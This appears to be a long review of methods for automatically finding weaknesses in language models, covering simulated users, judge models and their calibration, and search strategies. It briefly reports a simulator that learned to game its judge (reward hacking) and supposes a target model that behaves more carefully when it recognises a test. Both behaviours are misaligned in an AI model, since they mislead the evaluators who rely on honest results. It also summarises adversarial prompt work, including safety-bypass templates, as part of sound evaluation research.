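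A fixed script makes tests easy to repeat. PRISM runs the same tests every day, so if a result changes, the customer's lines can't be the cause. But the customer can't respond to what the agent says. If the agent asks for an order number and the next scripted line is "It's too expensive", the rest of the conversation makes little sense, and the judge may blame the agent.

Chaitanya and Gundakaram report 99% reliability over three weeks, where reliability is the share of daily test runs without a failure. PRISM had already revised the agents' instructions until they passed those same tests. The figure doesn't measure how many real conversations went well.

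### Simulated users that respond

A simulated user that reads the agent's messages can answer an unexpected question. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), the simulator receives some of a real person's earlier messages, a summary of that person's traits, and the conversation so far, and writes the person's next message.

Large general-purpose models aren't very good at simulating users. GPT-5 wrote long, cautious messages that sounded more like an assistant than a user, and it scored little better than the far smaller Qwen3-8B. In a search for weaknesses, a simulated user who explains every request fully and politely will probably miss failures that short or vague messages would cause.

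Wang and colleagues trained a simulator, Qwen3-8B, to write more like a person. During training, a judge model compared the simulator's message with the one the real person had sent and gave a score *s* from 1 to 7. A score of 1 meant the real message was clearly the human one, 4 meant the judge could not tell, and 7 meant the simulator's message seemed clearly human. The reward was (min(*s*, 5) − 1)/6, so scores above 5 earned nothing extra. Without this cap, the simulator had learned to exploit the judge by writing messages that seemed more human than real ones.

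The researchers then recruited 360 people to make the same comparison. They collected 600 choices for each combination of simulator version and conversation type. A simulator that readers can't distinguish from the real person should be chosen half the time. In conversations with chatbots, readers chose the new simulator 57% of the time, give or take 5 points, compared with 49% for the version before this training. In Reddit discussions, the figures were 50% and 41%.

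The 57% is slightly too high for a faithful simulator, since it means that readers found the simulated messages more convincing than the real ones. The 49% is also hard to interpret, because it implies that the earlier version was already indistinguishable from people in chat, yet a different judge model rated that version well below the new one. People may be poor at this task, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

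This test covers one message at a time, each following a real conversation. In a full simulation, the simulator has to build on its own earlier messages, and small oddities can accumulate.

*SimAI* (Li, Narang and colleagues, 2026) tested longer exchanges by having 30 mental-health professionals and trainees interview simulated patients. The simulator uses a patient's profile and a network of causes and effects among the patient's thoughts, feelings and behaviour. Some links stay hidden at first, so a patient might avoid a painful subject until a question brings it up. On average, the interviewers rated SimAI as more authentic than the other patient simulators in the study.

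The researchers also measured how much the simulated patient varied when they ran the same short profile four times. They extracted details of the patient's behaviour from each run and compared them using the Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the share of details two runs have in common. SimAI averaged 0.973, so its runs shared very few details. It was less faithful to the profile than a simulator called Roleplay-DOH, scoring 0.941 against 0.994.

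Variety is useful in a search because four nearly identical patients are little better than one. But these scores only rank the simulators against one another. They don't measure how much real patients with the same short profile would differ, so we can't tell whether 0.973 is about right or far too high.

### Checking a simulated user against real conversations

For a weakness search, leading the target into the same failures as real users do matters more than sounding human. One way to check the simulator is to identify what each user wanted in recorded conversations with the target, then have the simulator pursue the same goals with the same target. The same judge marks both sets of conversations. If users asking for refunds run into failures 20% of the time and the simulator runs into them 5% of the time, the simulator is missing something about how people ask for refunds.

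This check needs enough recorded conversations in each region, and developers of a new product won't have them. They can still compare the length, wording and variety of simulated messages with those of real messages from a similar product, as Lu and colleagues did with shoppers. If the simulator's messages are three times as long as real ones, the simulator needs work before anyone uses it to look for failures.

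The target might also behave differently when a conversation looks like a test. If it is more careful in tests, the search will find too few failures. Human ratings of realism can't rule this out, because the target may react to patterns that readers don't notice, such as a simulated user tidily listing every relevant fact.

Pairing real and simulated messages that make the same request, then comparing the target's failure rates on them, would show whether the simulation changes the result. If the rates differ, the cause could be the wording itself rather than the target's recognition of a test. Asking the target to separate real messages from simulated ones is a weaker test, because it would show only whether the target can tell them apart, not whether this affects its answers.

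### Stand-in models

Screening questions with a stand-in model reduces the number of calls to an expensive target. The search can send the target only the questions that a cheaper model fails, or only those that a predictor trained on earlier questions and verdicts predicts the target will fail.

How much a stand-in saves depends on the rest of the search. In ProbeLLM's runs from MMLU questions, judging and tool use took 73% of the tokens (the pieces of text that models process) for questions on new topics, and 48% for variations on earlier ones. Even a stand-in that used no tokens would therefore have saved at most 27% of them in the first case and 52% in the second. The saving in dollars could be larger if the target's price per token is high. A predictor can save more, because the questions it rejects don't have to be answered or judged. But it learns only from questions the search has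 already tried, so its predictions about new topics are little more than guesses.

A stand-in is useful only if its weaknesses resemble the target's. *AdversaBench* (Khandelwal, 2026) tested this with two Llama models from Meta. A program altered 45 prompts until Llama 3.1 8B failed each of them. Khandelwal then gave 15 of the successful prompts to the much larger Llama 3.3 70B. In a preliminary review by hand, "a substantial fraction" of them also made the larger model fail, though the paper gives no exact rate. Prompts with conflicting or misleading instructions transferred best, while those that used templates for getting round safety training were less consistent.

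This is weak evidence even apart from the small sample. The 70B model wrote most of the altered prompts and was one of the three judges that confirmed the original failures, so it was hardly an independent test subject. Some of the prompts may also be difficult for any model. One asks for both a summary in exactly three sentences and a detailed explanation. Breaking the sentence limit counts as a failure under the stated rule, but if two models both break it, the reason may be the awkward request more than a shared weakness. Testing the 70B model on the original prompts would show how many it fails without the alterations.

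The evidence that models share weaknesses is stronger for whole categories of questions than for single prompts. The weak categories that Sobhani and colleagues drew from one Claude model's errors were also hard for other Claude models, and questions that fit GPT-4's error patterns were hard for Claude 3 and Llama 3.

But transfer can fail when models have different gaps in their knowledge. Mistral-7B, a small model, was among the models that did better than Gemini Pro on Fordism and the Permian extinction. If it had stood in for Gemini Pro, the search would have been less likely to explore those topics. An older version of the target isn't a perfect substitute either. When Huang and colleagues mapped the failures of successive GPT and Mistral models, only some clusters persisted from version to version.

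A stand-in's two kinds of error have very different consequences. Suppose the target would fail 1,000 of 10,000 questions, and the stand-in fails 4,000, including 800 of those 1,000. Passing on only the 4,000 saves 6,000 calls to the target and still finds 800 failures, but it misses the other 200. The 3,200 questions that only the stand-in fails waste some money but do no lasting harm, because the target answers them correctly and the search drops them.

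The 200 missed failures are more serious, because nothing in the results shows that they exist. They are also weaknesses the stand-in doesn't share, which may particularly interest a developer. To estimate how many there are, the search can ask the target a random sample of the 6,000 rejected questions. In this example, a sample of 300 would turn up about ten failures. If most of them concern one topic, the search should ask the target its questions on that topic directly, without filtering them through the stand-in.

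## Scoring the answers with a judge model

A judge model is one way to score each of the target's answers, but a short program works better for some questions.

### Four ways to score an answer

Suppose the question is "How many years passed between 27 BC and AD 68? Explain it to a ten-year-old." The reference answer is 94. The target replies that 95 years passed, because 27 BC was 27 years before year 0 and AD 68 was 68 years after it.

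| Method | What it works from | Verdict on this answer | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | The number in the answer and the number 94 | Failure | Rejects "ninety-four" written in words |
| Judge with a reference answer | The question, the answer and the number 94 | Failure | Repeats any error in the reference answer |
| Judge with a rubric | A list of requirements: gives a number, explains the step from BC to AD, uses simple words, contains no factual error | Three points out of four, or four if the judge believes in a year 0 | Passes a wrong answer that is well presented |
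| Judge alone | The question and the answer | Depends on the judge's own arithmetic | Makes the same mistake as the target |

Answers can be scored in four ways, given here in order of preference. A program costs almost nothing to run and gives the same verdict every time, but it needs something it can check mechanically, such as a number, a word limit or code that must pass tests. A judge model with a reference answer can score answers however they are worded, because it only has to decide whether the two answers agree. A judge with a rubric suits requests with no single correct reply, such as the letters of condolence that Huang and colleagues left out of ProbeLLM. A judge with neither a reference answer nor a rubric has to solve the question before it can score the answer, so it is least reliable on questions that are hard for language models.

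A search can mix the methods. Here a program could check the number while a judge with a rubric scores the explanation.

Using a judge model where a program would do can introduce errors. When an AdversaBench prompt asked for exactly three sentences, the target wrote several paragraphs. Qwen3 32B, one of the three judge models Khandelwal used, still passed the answer, though a program that counts sentences would have caught the error.

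### False alarms and missed failures

A judge can mark an acceptable answer as a failure (a false alarm) or pass a wrong answer (a missed failure). To count these errors, people label a set of answers and compare their labels with the judge's verdicts. The counts below are invented.

| | Judge marks a failure | Judge marks a pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People find a failure | 140 | 60 (missed failures) | 200 |
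| People find the answer acceptable | 80 (false alarms) | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

The judge's *detection rate* is the share of real failures that it marks, here 140 of 200, or 70%. Its *false-alarm rate* is the share of acceptable answers that it marks as failures, here 80 of 800, or 10%.

The observed failure rate of 22% is close to the true rate of 20% only because the 80 false alarms roughly offset the 60 missed failures. The list of failures is much less accurate than the rate, since 36% of its entries are false alarms.

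The judge's errors no longer cancel out when the true failure rate changes. If the target failed 2% of the questions in a region, the same judge would mark 11% as failures, and almost nine in ten of those would be false alarms. If the target failed 60%, the judge would mark 46%. With these error rates, the judge overestimates the failure rate in regions where it is below 25% and underestimates it where it is above 25%, so the difference between easy and hard regions looks smaller than it is.

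### Correcting the observed rate

If we know how often the judge makes each kind of error, we can work back to the true failure rate. Call the true rate *T*, the observed rate *O*, the detection rate *D* and the false-alarm rate *A*. The answers that the judge marks as failures are the real failures it detects, which make up *T* × *D* of all answers, and the acceptable answers it wrongly marks, which make up (1 − *T*) × *A*. So

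*O* = *TD* + (1 − *T*)*A* = *A* + *T*(*D* − *A*)

and solving for *T* gives

*T* = (*O* − *A*) / (*D* − *A*).

For the judge in the table, this is (0.22 − 0.10) / (0.70 − 0.10) = 0.20, the rate that people found.

The formula works only if *D* is larger than *A*. If the judge marks right and wrong answers as failures equally often, its marks carry no information, and the formula divides by zero because *D* equals *A*. In a region with few failures, *O* can fall below *A* by chance and make the estimate negative, and the usual practice is then to report zero. The formula corrects only the failure rate and can't identify which 80 of the 220 marked failures are false alarms, so someone still has to read all 220.

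Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to judge models. The paper estimates accuracy instead of failure, so its "positive" result is a correct answer, and its symbols need translating to estimate a failure rate.

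| Lee and colleagues | Meaning | In terms of failures |
|---|---|---|
| θ | True accuracy | 1 − *T* |
| *p̂* | Share of answers judged correct | 1 − *O* |
| *q*₁ ("sensitivity") | Chance that the judge accepts a correct answer | 1 − *A* |
| *q*₀ ("specificity") | Chance that the judge rejects an incorrect answer | *D* |

Their estimate is θ̂ = (*p̂* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1), and substituting the right-hand column gives the formula above. In this paper, "sensitivity" refers to accepting correct answers, though someone looking for failures would naturally take it to mean the detection rate.

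The invented judge has the same error rates as the one Lee and colleagues simulated. They ran 10,000 simulations at each of 21 levels of accuracy. At all but a few levels, the usual 95% confidence interval, calculated from the judge's raw verdicts, almost never contained the true accuracy. The corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time at every level.

### Collecting calibration data

In practice *D* and *A* are unknown, and estimating them requires a *calibration set* of answers that people and the judge have both scored. The simplest way to build one is to draw the target's answers at random and have people label them without seeing the judge's verdicts.

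If people label only the answers that the judge marked as failures, they cannot measure the detection rate. In the example, they would find that 64% of those answers are real failures, but their sample would contain none of the 60 failures that the judge missed.

A calibration set is a sample, so its estimates of *D* and *A* are uncertain, and that uncertainty carries over to the corrected rate. If the judge scores *n* answers and the calibration set contains *m*₁ real failures and *m*₂ acceptable answers, the variance of the corrected rate is roughly

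[*O*(1 − *O*)/*n* + *T*²*D*(1 − *D*)/*m*₁ + (1 − *T*)²*A*(1 − *A*)/*m*₂] / (*D* − *A*)².

With 1,000 judged answers and 100 calibration answers of each kind, the corrected rate is 20%, give or take 9.4 points. Most of that margin of error comes from the calibration set, so judging an unlimited number of answers would reduce it only to 8.4 points.

Lee and colleagues narrow the interval by labelling a small pilot set, such as ten failures and ten acceptable answers, and using it to choose how many labels of each kind to collect. Here their rule would give about 67 failures and 133 acceptable answers, which reduces the margin to about 8.8 points. But people can't tell which answers are real failures until they label them, so if the target fails 20% of the time, they have to read about 335 random answers to find 67 failures.

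If people are going to label 200 answers anyway, they could estimate the failure rate directly from those labels, without the judge. In this example, the margin would be 5.5 points, which is narrower than the judge's margin after correction. Lee and colleagues calculated how accurate a judge must be to improve on this direct estimate. If it is equally accurate on failures and acceptable answers, and can score unlimited answers for free, it must be right about 85% of the time when the true failure rate is 50%, and about 89% when the rate is 20%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer, was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, even the small GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

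A search needs a verdict after every question, so it can't simply have people score the answers. A calibration set might also be reused for many regions and several target models, while 200 human labels describe only the set of answers they were drawn from.

### Sharing one calibration set

Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the failure rate in the calibration set differs from the rate in the test. This helps a weakness search, which deliberately raises the failure rate. But their result assumes that the detection and false-alarm rates stay the same.

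Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small models, Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology and mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro. The judges were Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B. In biology, Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen 2.5's.

| Estimated lead of Gemma 3 in biology, in points | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
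|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Corrected with a shared calibration set | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Corrected with a set for each model | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, with a set for each model | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The raw verdicts put the wrong model ahead. Correcting them with a shared calibration set increased that model's false lead, roughly doubling it with Gemma 4 31B as judge and multiplying it by 2.6 with Mistral Large. The 95% intervals for these corrected estimates excluded zero, so a reader would have had no reason to doubt them.

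This follows from the formula. When both models share *A* and *D*, the *A* cancels on subtraction, so the corrected difference is the raw difference divided by (*D* − *A*). As long as *D* is larger than *A*, the correction can enlarge a difference but cannot reverse it. With Gemma 4 31B as judge, *D* − *A* was 0.528 on Qwen's answers, so the raw difference of 11.5 becomes 21.8, the figure in the table.

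The same judge's *D* − *A* was 0.181 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.094 on Mistral Large's, so it marked Mistral Large's wrong answers as failures only nine percentage points more often than its right ones. Using a separate calibration set for each model removes the false confidence, but dividing by such a small *D* − *A* makes the intervals too wide to use. PPI++ avoids the division. It makes an estimate from people's labels of each model's own answers, then adjusts the estimate using the judge's verdicts on many more answers, giving the judge less weight when it is poor. PPI++ correctly identified which model was ahead but overstated the lead.

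Fiedler recommends reporting *D* − *A* for each model, along with the difference between the models, before trusting a shared set. The shared correction can still mislead when the two models' values are similar. In mathematics, the values were close enough for chance to explain the gap, and the models' true accuracies differed by only 0.3 points, but the shared correction put Qwen 5.7 to 8.9 points ahead, depending on the judge, with intervals that excluded zero.

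Any region important enough to report probably needs its own set of human labels. In his figures for Gemma 4 31B judging Gemma 3, *D* − *A* was 0.64 in mathematics and 0.18 in biology, so calibrating the judge on mathematics and applying the result to biology would give a badly wrong failure rate.

### Biases that change the error rates

Some of this variation has identifiable causes. A judge might be lenient towards models from its own family, perhaps because their answers resemble its own. A weakness search using that judge would then miss more failures in target models from that family.

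Fiedler's comparison allows a rough check of whether judges favour models from their own family, because one of his two judges is a Gemma model. Both judges underrated Gemma 3 relative to Qwen. The Gemma judge did so by slightly less, 1.2 points in biology and 0.8 in mathematics, which could easily be chance. In AdversaBench, the target was a Llama model, and the Llama judge passed one answer while each of the other two judges passed three. Neither study shows much favouritism, but neither was designed to measure it, and both are too small to rule it out. A proper test would have judges from several families score the same human-labelled answers and compare how often each judge misses failures by models from its own family.

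Length and style can also influence a verdict, and Lee and colleagues note that their basic correction accounts for neither. Suppose the judge with a 70% detection rate detects only half of the failures when answers are long. In a region where every answer is long and 40% are wrong, the judge would flag 26% as wrong, and the standard correction would raise the estimate only to 27%. Calibrating separately on long and short answers would fix this but would require more labels.

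The judge's verdicts also depend on the wording of its instructions. If the target answers "about 95 years" and the reference answer is 94, a judge instructed to check for an exact match should mark a failure, while one instructed to check for agreement in substance may well pass it. Detection and false-alarm rates therefore apply only to the judge and instructions used to measure them. After changing either, a developer can measure the rates again on the old calibration answers without asking people to relabel them.

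Judge models still need calibration even with better instructions. Fiedler cites evidence that judges make errors after their prompts have been optimized, and a 2025 benchmark, JudgeBench, on which judges' accuracy ranged from near chance to around 80%.

### Agreement with people

Huang and colleagues report that ProbeLLM's judge, GPT-5.2, agreed with human annotators on every audited case. Lu and colleagues report that, on 30 of the shopping assistant's answers, their helpfulness judge had a correlation of 0.75 with the majority vote of three experts.

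ProbeLLM's judge and the annotators were both given a reference answer, so they only had to decide whether two answers matched, whereas the helpfulness judge had to decide whether an answer met a shopper's needs, which people can reasonably disagree about. Experts agreed only moderately when they rated the realism and relevance of the shoppers' questions (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level).

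ProbeLLM's figure is the share of identical verdicts, while the shopping figure is a rank correlation, which measures how similarly the judge and the experts ordered the answers. A judge that scored every answer two points too low would still have a perfect rank correlation, but it would mark far too many answers as unhelpful. So we can't use the 0.75 to derive a detection rate or a false-alarm rate, or to correct the judge's figure of 56.3% unhelpful answers. With only 30 answers, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.53 to 0.87.

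ProbeLLM's perfect score also has limits, partly because Huang and colleagues don't say how many cases were audited. If it was 50, a judge with a 6% error rate would have about a one in twenty chance of making no errors. With 300 cases, a judge with a 1% error rate would have about the same chance. The audit also covers only the comparison with the reference answer, so it doesn't count false alarms caused by the 6.4% of reference answers that were wrong.

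### Panels of judges

A common response to a single judge's errors is to use several judges. In AdversaBench, three models vote on each answer: Llama 3.3 70B, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3 32B. If all three vote for failure, the program records a failure. If they disagree, GPT-4o mini decides.

Any two of the judges agreed on 80% to 87% of the answers. (These percentages fit the pilot's 30 prompts better than the full study's 45.) But the judges marked nearly every answer as a failure, so judges voting at random in the same proportions would have agreed about as often. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ), where *P*ₒ is the observed agreement and *P*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. For the Llama and OpenAI judges, *P*ₒ was 0.867 and *P*ₑ was 0.873, which gives a kappa of −0.05.

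When almost all answers are failures, a kappa near zero doesn't prove that the judges were guessing, because there are too few passes to show whether they can recognize one. Khandelwal considers the split votes more informative. The judges split on none of the 15 reasoning prompts, 2 of the 15 tool-use prompts and 5 of the 15 instruction-following prompts. Many of the instruction-following prompts set rules that a program could check, such as a fixed number of sentences or a letter to avoid.

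The tiebreaker seems to have added little to these results. The three judges split on seven decisions and cast seven votes to pass in total, so every split was two to one for failure. GPT-4o mini confirmed all seven failures, as a simple majority vote would have done.

How much a panel helps depends on whether its members make the same mistakes. Suppose each of three judges has a false-alarm rate of 10%. If their errors are independent, a majority vote has a false-alarm rate of 2.8%. If they always err on the same answers, the panel's rate is still 10%, and the two extra judges add nothing. If all three err together on 6% of acceptable answers and independently on the rest, with each judge's overall rate still 10%, the majority's rate is about 6.5%.

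A flawed reference answer or rubric causes this kind of shared error because every judge reads the same one. In AdversaBench, all three judges used descriptions of correct behaviour that Khandelwal wrote and no one else validated. If a description is wrong, a unanimous vote shows only that the judges followed it. GPT-4o mini was both a judge and the model that wrote the altered prompts whenever the first attempt failed to make the target model err.

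Choosing judges from different companies may reduce errors caused by gaps in one model's knowledge, though models trained on similar text can share those gaps. People can check this by labeling a sample of answers and counting how often all the judges are wrong at once. If three judges each wrongly rejected 10% of acceptable answers and their errors were independent, all three would reject about one acceptable answer in 1,000. If they all reject one in 20, checking the reference answers will do more good than adding a fourth judge.

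## Choosing the next question

After each verdict, the search can test a known weakness further or look for a new one. Suppose it has 100 questions and spreads them evenly over 50 topics. If the target fails half of all questions on one topic, there is a 25% chance that it answers both of that topic's questions correctly and the search misses the weakness. If the search instead uses most of its questions on the first topic where it finds a failure, it tests that topic thoroughly but has few questions left for the other 49.

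Statisticians call this kind of choice the multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler deciding which of several slot machines to play next without knowing how often each one pays out. In a search for a model's weaknesses, each machine is a kind of question, and a payout is a wrong answer from the model.

### ProbeLLM's two trees

ProbeLLM keeps its questions in two trees, which Huang and colleagues call "Macro" and "Micro". Each new question in the Macro tree moves to a different topic, while each new question in the Micro tree is a variation on an earlier one.

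The search begins with questions from an existing benchmark and asks them until the target has failed a set number. Each of those failures becomes a starting node in both trees. A node holds one question and its result, plus two counts: how many later questions the search has reached through this node, and how many of those the target failed. Each round has five steps:

1. The program picks the broad or the local tree, using the selection score explained below.
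2. It moves down that tree, picking the child with the highest score each time, until it reaches a node with room for another child.
3. The generator writes a new question from that node. In the local tree, it changes a detail such as a name. In the broad tree, the program sorts earlier questions into groups by their embeddings, takes the most central question from each group, and tells the generator to write about a different topic from all of them.
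4. The target answers, and the judge compares the answer with the reference.
5. The program adds one to the first count of every node on the path, and one to the second count as well if the target failed.

The rounds continue until the budget runs out or the search has collected enough failures.

The selection score for a child *v* of node *u* is

score(*v*) = *E*(*v*)/*N*(*v*) + β√(ln *N*(*u*) / *N*(*v*))

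where *N* is the number of visits (the first count) and *E* is the number of failures (the second). The first term is the child's failure rate so far. The second is a bonus for children that the search has rarely visited, and β sets its size.

Suppose the local tree starts from three failures, A, B and C, has no room for a fourth, and has had 20 visits.

| Child | Visits | Failures | Failure rate | Score with β = 0.5 | Score with β = 0.1 |
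|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.11 | 0.62 |
| C | 8 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.31 |

With β at 0.5, the search picks B. A has the higher failure rate, but the search has visited B only twice, so B gets a much larger bonus. With β at 0.1, B's bonus is too small to make up for its lower failure rate, and the search picks A. The choice changes at a β of about 0.15.

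If β is 0.5 and the target passes the next question under B, B's record becomes one failure in three and its score drops to 0.84. A's score is now 0.88, so the search moves to A. If the target fails the question, B's score rises to 1.17 and the search stays on B.

Huang and colleagues also offer a proof that, as the budget grows without limit, the search finds failures at close to the best possible rate. The proof uses a known bound on how often this kind of rule picks a worse child: at most 8 ln *n*/Δ² + 1 + π²/3 times on average in *n* visits, where Δ is the difference between the two failure rates. With 100 visits and a difference of 30 percentage points, the bound is about 414, so the rule could pick the worse child every time without exceeding it. The proof therefore doesn't show that the search works well at the budgets they used.

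### Depth, balance and cost

Huang and colleagues gave each target 100 simulations on each of five benchmarks. Questions deeper in the trees generally produced more failures on four of the benchmarks. The fifth, SuperGLUE, showed a slight drop at depth 4, which the team attributes to the search running out of new failures.

The selection rule partly causes the increase with depth, because it adds more questions to branches where the target has been failing, so the deep questions mostly descend from hard ones. A fairer test of depth would start from the same failures and compare several generations of follow-ups with an equal number of direct follow-ups.

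Across the 12 targets and five benchmarks, the broad tree received between 27% and 82% of the questions. On HellaSwag, a benchmark about everyday situations, it received more than half of the questions for every target. Huang and colleagues found no consistent relationship between this share and the failure rate, and concluded that adapting the balance between the trees matters more than any fixed ratio.

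Their data can't quite support that conclusion, because the program set the balance itself in response to the verdicts. Nobody ran the same target with the balance fixed at, say, 80% broad and then at 20%. The results do show that very different balances can produce similar failure rates. Two of their experiments used GPT-4o mini and MMLU questions. In one, the broad tree received 54% of the questions and the failure rate was 65%. In the other, it received 16% and the failure rate was 71%.

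Each question costs 5 to 10 cents, depending on the benchmark and the tree, and the 500 questions for one target cost between $32 and $43. The cost per failure is higher and grows as the target improves. MMLU questions cost about 9 cents each on average, and DeepSeek-V3.2 failed 36% of them, so each failure cost about 25 cents.

### Following errors through an encyclopedia

A search for gaps in factual knowledge can move through existing texts instead of building a tree. *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base* (Song, Ding and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach, applying a method called SEA (short for "stochastic error ascent") to 28.8 million paragraphs from Wikipedia. SEA assumes that if a model doesn't know the facts in one paragraph, it probably doesn't know those in similar paragraphs either.

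SEA starts with 40 paragraphs drawn from 13 broad categories. GPT-4o writes multiple-choice questions about each paragraph and rewords them, producing 25 questions per paragraph. The target model answers without seeing the paragraph. If it gets more than half of the 25 wrong, the paragraph becomes a "source error".

For each source error, SEA finds the 50 most similar paragraphs by searching first for similar articles and then for similar paragraphs within them. It draws the next 40 paragraphs at random from the results. Twenty steps produce 800 paragraphs and 20,000 questions.

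SEA also records which source errors led to which later ones. It stops using a source error as a starting point if the target's average error rate on everything descended from that error is below 50%. In a test on four models, the error rate barely rose when the program drew paragraphs at random, but it did rise when the program followed similar errors. After a few steps, dropping poor starting points produced a higher error rate than keeping them.

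Song and colleagues compared SEA with AutoBencher, which gives its generator Wikipedia articles or code, using 2,000 questions from each method. The eight target models got an average of 38% of SEA's questions wrong and 30% of AutoBencher's, so SEA found 26.7% more errors. It also cost one-ninth as much per error. The extra errors explain little of that saving, so most of it must come from cheaper questions. A complete search of GPT-4o cost about $41, or 0.2 cents per question, compared with 5 to 10 cents for ProbeLLM. SEA's multiple-choice answers don't need a judge model, and one paragraph supplies the material for 25 questions.

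The second comparison was with Automated Capability Discovery, or ACD. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (2025), one model acts as a scientist and invents tasks for another model or for itself. Each task comes with instructions and a way of scoring the result. In one simple task, the model has to repeat a message exactly, and a program compares its output with the original. The scientist model then refines its tasks in search of interesting or surprising results.

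Song and colleagues report that SEA found 40.7 times as many errors as ACD, and that ACD's cost per error was 599 times SEA's. These figures are much weaker evidence than the comparison with AutoBencher. They use different units, since Song and colleagues counted failed tasks for ACD and paragraphs on which the target got most of the questions wrong for SEA. ACD also looks for surprising successes, not just failures. And if both methods had spent the same amount of money, ACD's cost per error would be 40.7 times SEA's, not 599 times, so either the spending was unequal or the two figures count errors differently.

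The quality of SEA's questions is also uncertain. Five students checked 1,000 of them against the source paragraphs and found every reference answer correct. But when Song and colleagues retested GPT-4o on 1,000 questions it had got wrong, this time including the relevant paragraph, it still answered only 28.6% correctly. They conclude that the model relies on its memory rather than the supplied text. It would be surprising if this happened so often, since GPT-4o had written these questions and answers from the same paragraphs. Some of the questions may be ambiguous or have faulty answer options, and checking the other 71.4% by hand would show whether this is the case.

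### Letting a language model plan

Meeting assistants answer questions about a meeting's transcript, such as who agreed to do what. In *Evaluation-as-Search*, Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues (2026) searched for questions that these assistants answer inaccurately or incompletely. A language model, the planner, decides what to ask about next. The researchers also tested the search with parts removed, so their study is the best evidence here on how much feedback helps.

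The planner works with "cognitive demands", the kinds of reasoning a question requires, such as remembering who said something, putting events in order or listing every item. In each round it reads a summary of past questions and scores, along with its own notes from earlier rounds, and proposes ten strategies. It can propose trying a new demand, using a different part of the transcript to retest one that has produced failures, or moving away from one that isn't producing them.

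A scoreboard ranks the demands using the same kind of formula as ProbeLLM, with the constant set to 1. A near miss counts as half a failure. The planner works without the transcript, so that its strategies don't center on whatever stands out in a particular meeting. A separate generator uses the transcript to turn each strategy into a question.

The program discards any question whose embedding has a cosine similarity above 0.85 with an earlier one (1 means the embeddings point in the same direction). A model also checks that each question sounds natural and that the transcript contains the answer. The judge then scores the assistant's answer from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the transcript and for completeness, and a score of 3 or less on either counts as a failure. The judge isn't given the strategy behind the question, because telling it that a question was meant to expose a misattributed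 remark, for example, might make it too quick to report one.

The researchers ran six versions of the search on five transcripts, three times each, with up to 200 questions per run. The table compares the full search with the four versions that chose questions differently.

| Version of the search | Failure rate | Minutes per run |
|---|---|---|
| Full search, ten questions per round | 7.1% | 35 |
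| One question per round | 6.5% | 153 |
| Planner without the scoreboard | 6.2% | 33 |
| All questions written at the start | 4.5% | 6 |
| Random demands, no planner | 2.9% | 15 |

Khairy and colleagues emphasize a ratio that overstates the effect of feedback: the full search finds 2.5 times as many failures as random demands. The version that wrote all its questions at the start also did better than random demands, with no feedback, just by writing questions it expected to be hard. Comparing the full search with that version (7.1% against 4.5%) gives a better estimate of what feedback adds, about 1.6 times as many failures. This comparison is still imperfect, because writing 200 questions in one go may also make them worse. A planner that runs for 20 rounds without seeing any verdicts would be a cleaner test.

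The timing of the failures does suggest that feedback helps. In the first round, the full search and the version with random demands found about the same number of failures. By round 15, the full search was finding 3.5 times as many.

The scoreboard seems to matter much less than the planner. Removing it lowered the failure rate by 0.9 points, which could easily be chance with only five transcripts. A planner can probably infer from the history which demands are productive. It's also unclear how much ProbeLLM's selection rule helps, since Huang and colleagues don't compare it with picking nodes at random. Updating the plan after every question instead of every ten made no clear difference either, and it took more than four times as long.

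A search can find hard questions without using earlier results to choose topics. Li and colleagues tested a version of AutoBencher that works this way. Its question sets were easier and less novel than the full version's, but harder and more novel than sets made by people. The researchers think it still beat the human-made sets because AutoBencher ranks its candidates at the end and keeps the best. That works when candidates take little compute, but the search has to test all of them on a model to find out which are hard.

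### Training the question writer

The methods so far change only the generator's instructions or source texts, not its abilities. In *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained the generator itself with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different outputs and training makes those with higher rewards more likely. The targets were vision-language models, which answer questions about images.

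In the main experiment, the generator and the target were both copies of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model from Alibaba. The generator wrote two questions about each of 1,000 photographs. The target answered them, and a larger model checked whether each question was valid and each answer correct. Training changed only the generator, so the method needs no access to the target beyond its answers.

The reward for a question was

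*R* = λ₁(*d*₁ + *d*₂)·*V*·(1 − *C*) − λ₂(1 − *V*)

where *V* is 1 for a valid question and 0 for an invalid one, *C* is 1 if the target answered correctly, and λ₁ and λ₂ are fixed weights. A valid question that the target fails earns a reward, an invalid question earns a penalty, and a valid question that the target answers correctly earns nothing.

The terms *d*₁ and *d*₂ reward variety. The first is 1 minus the question's similarity to the closest earlier failure on the same photograph. The second is 1/(1 + *c*), where *c* is the number of stored questions that start with the same two words. A "How many" question gets a value of 1 if no stored question starts that way, and 0.01 if 99 do.

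The target failed 47.6% of the valid questions from the trained generator, compared with 32.2% from the same generator before training. The failure rate was 39.9% with the best method that doesn't use reinforcement learning, which prompts the generator to write follow-up questions based on the target's first answers. The highest rate, 50.7%, came from a generator that first learned from questions in existing collections of failures and then had the same training.

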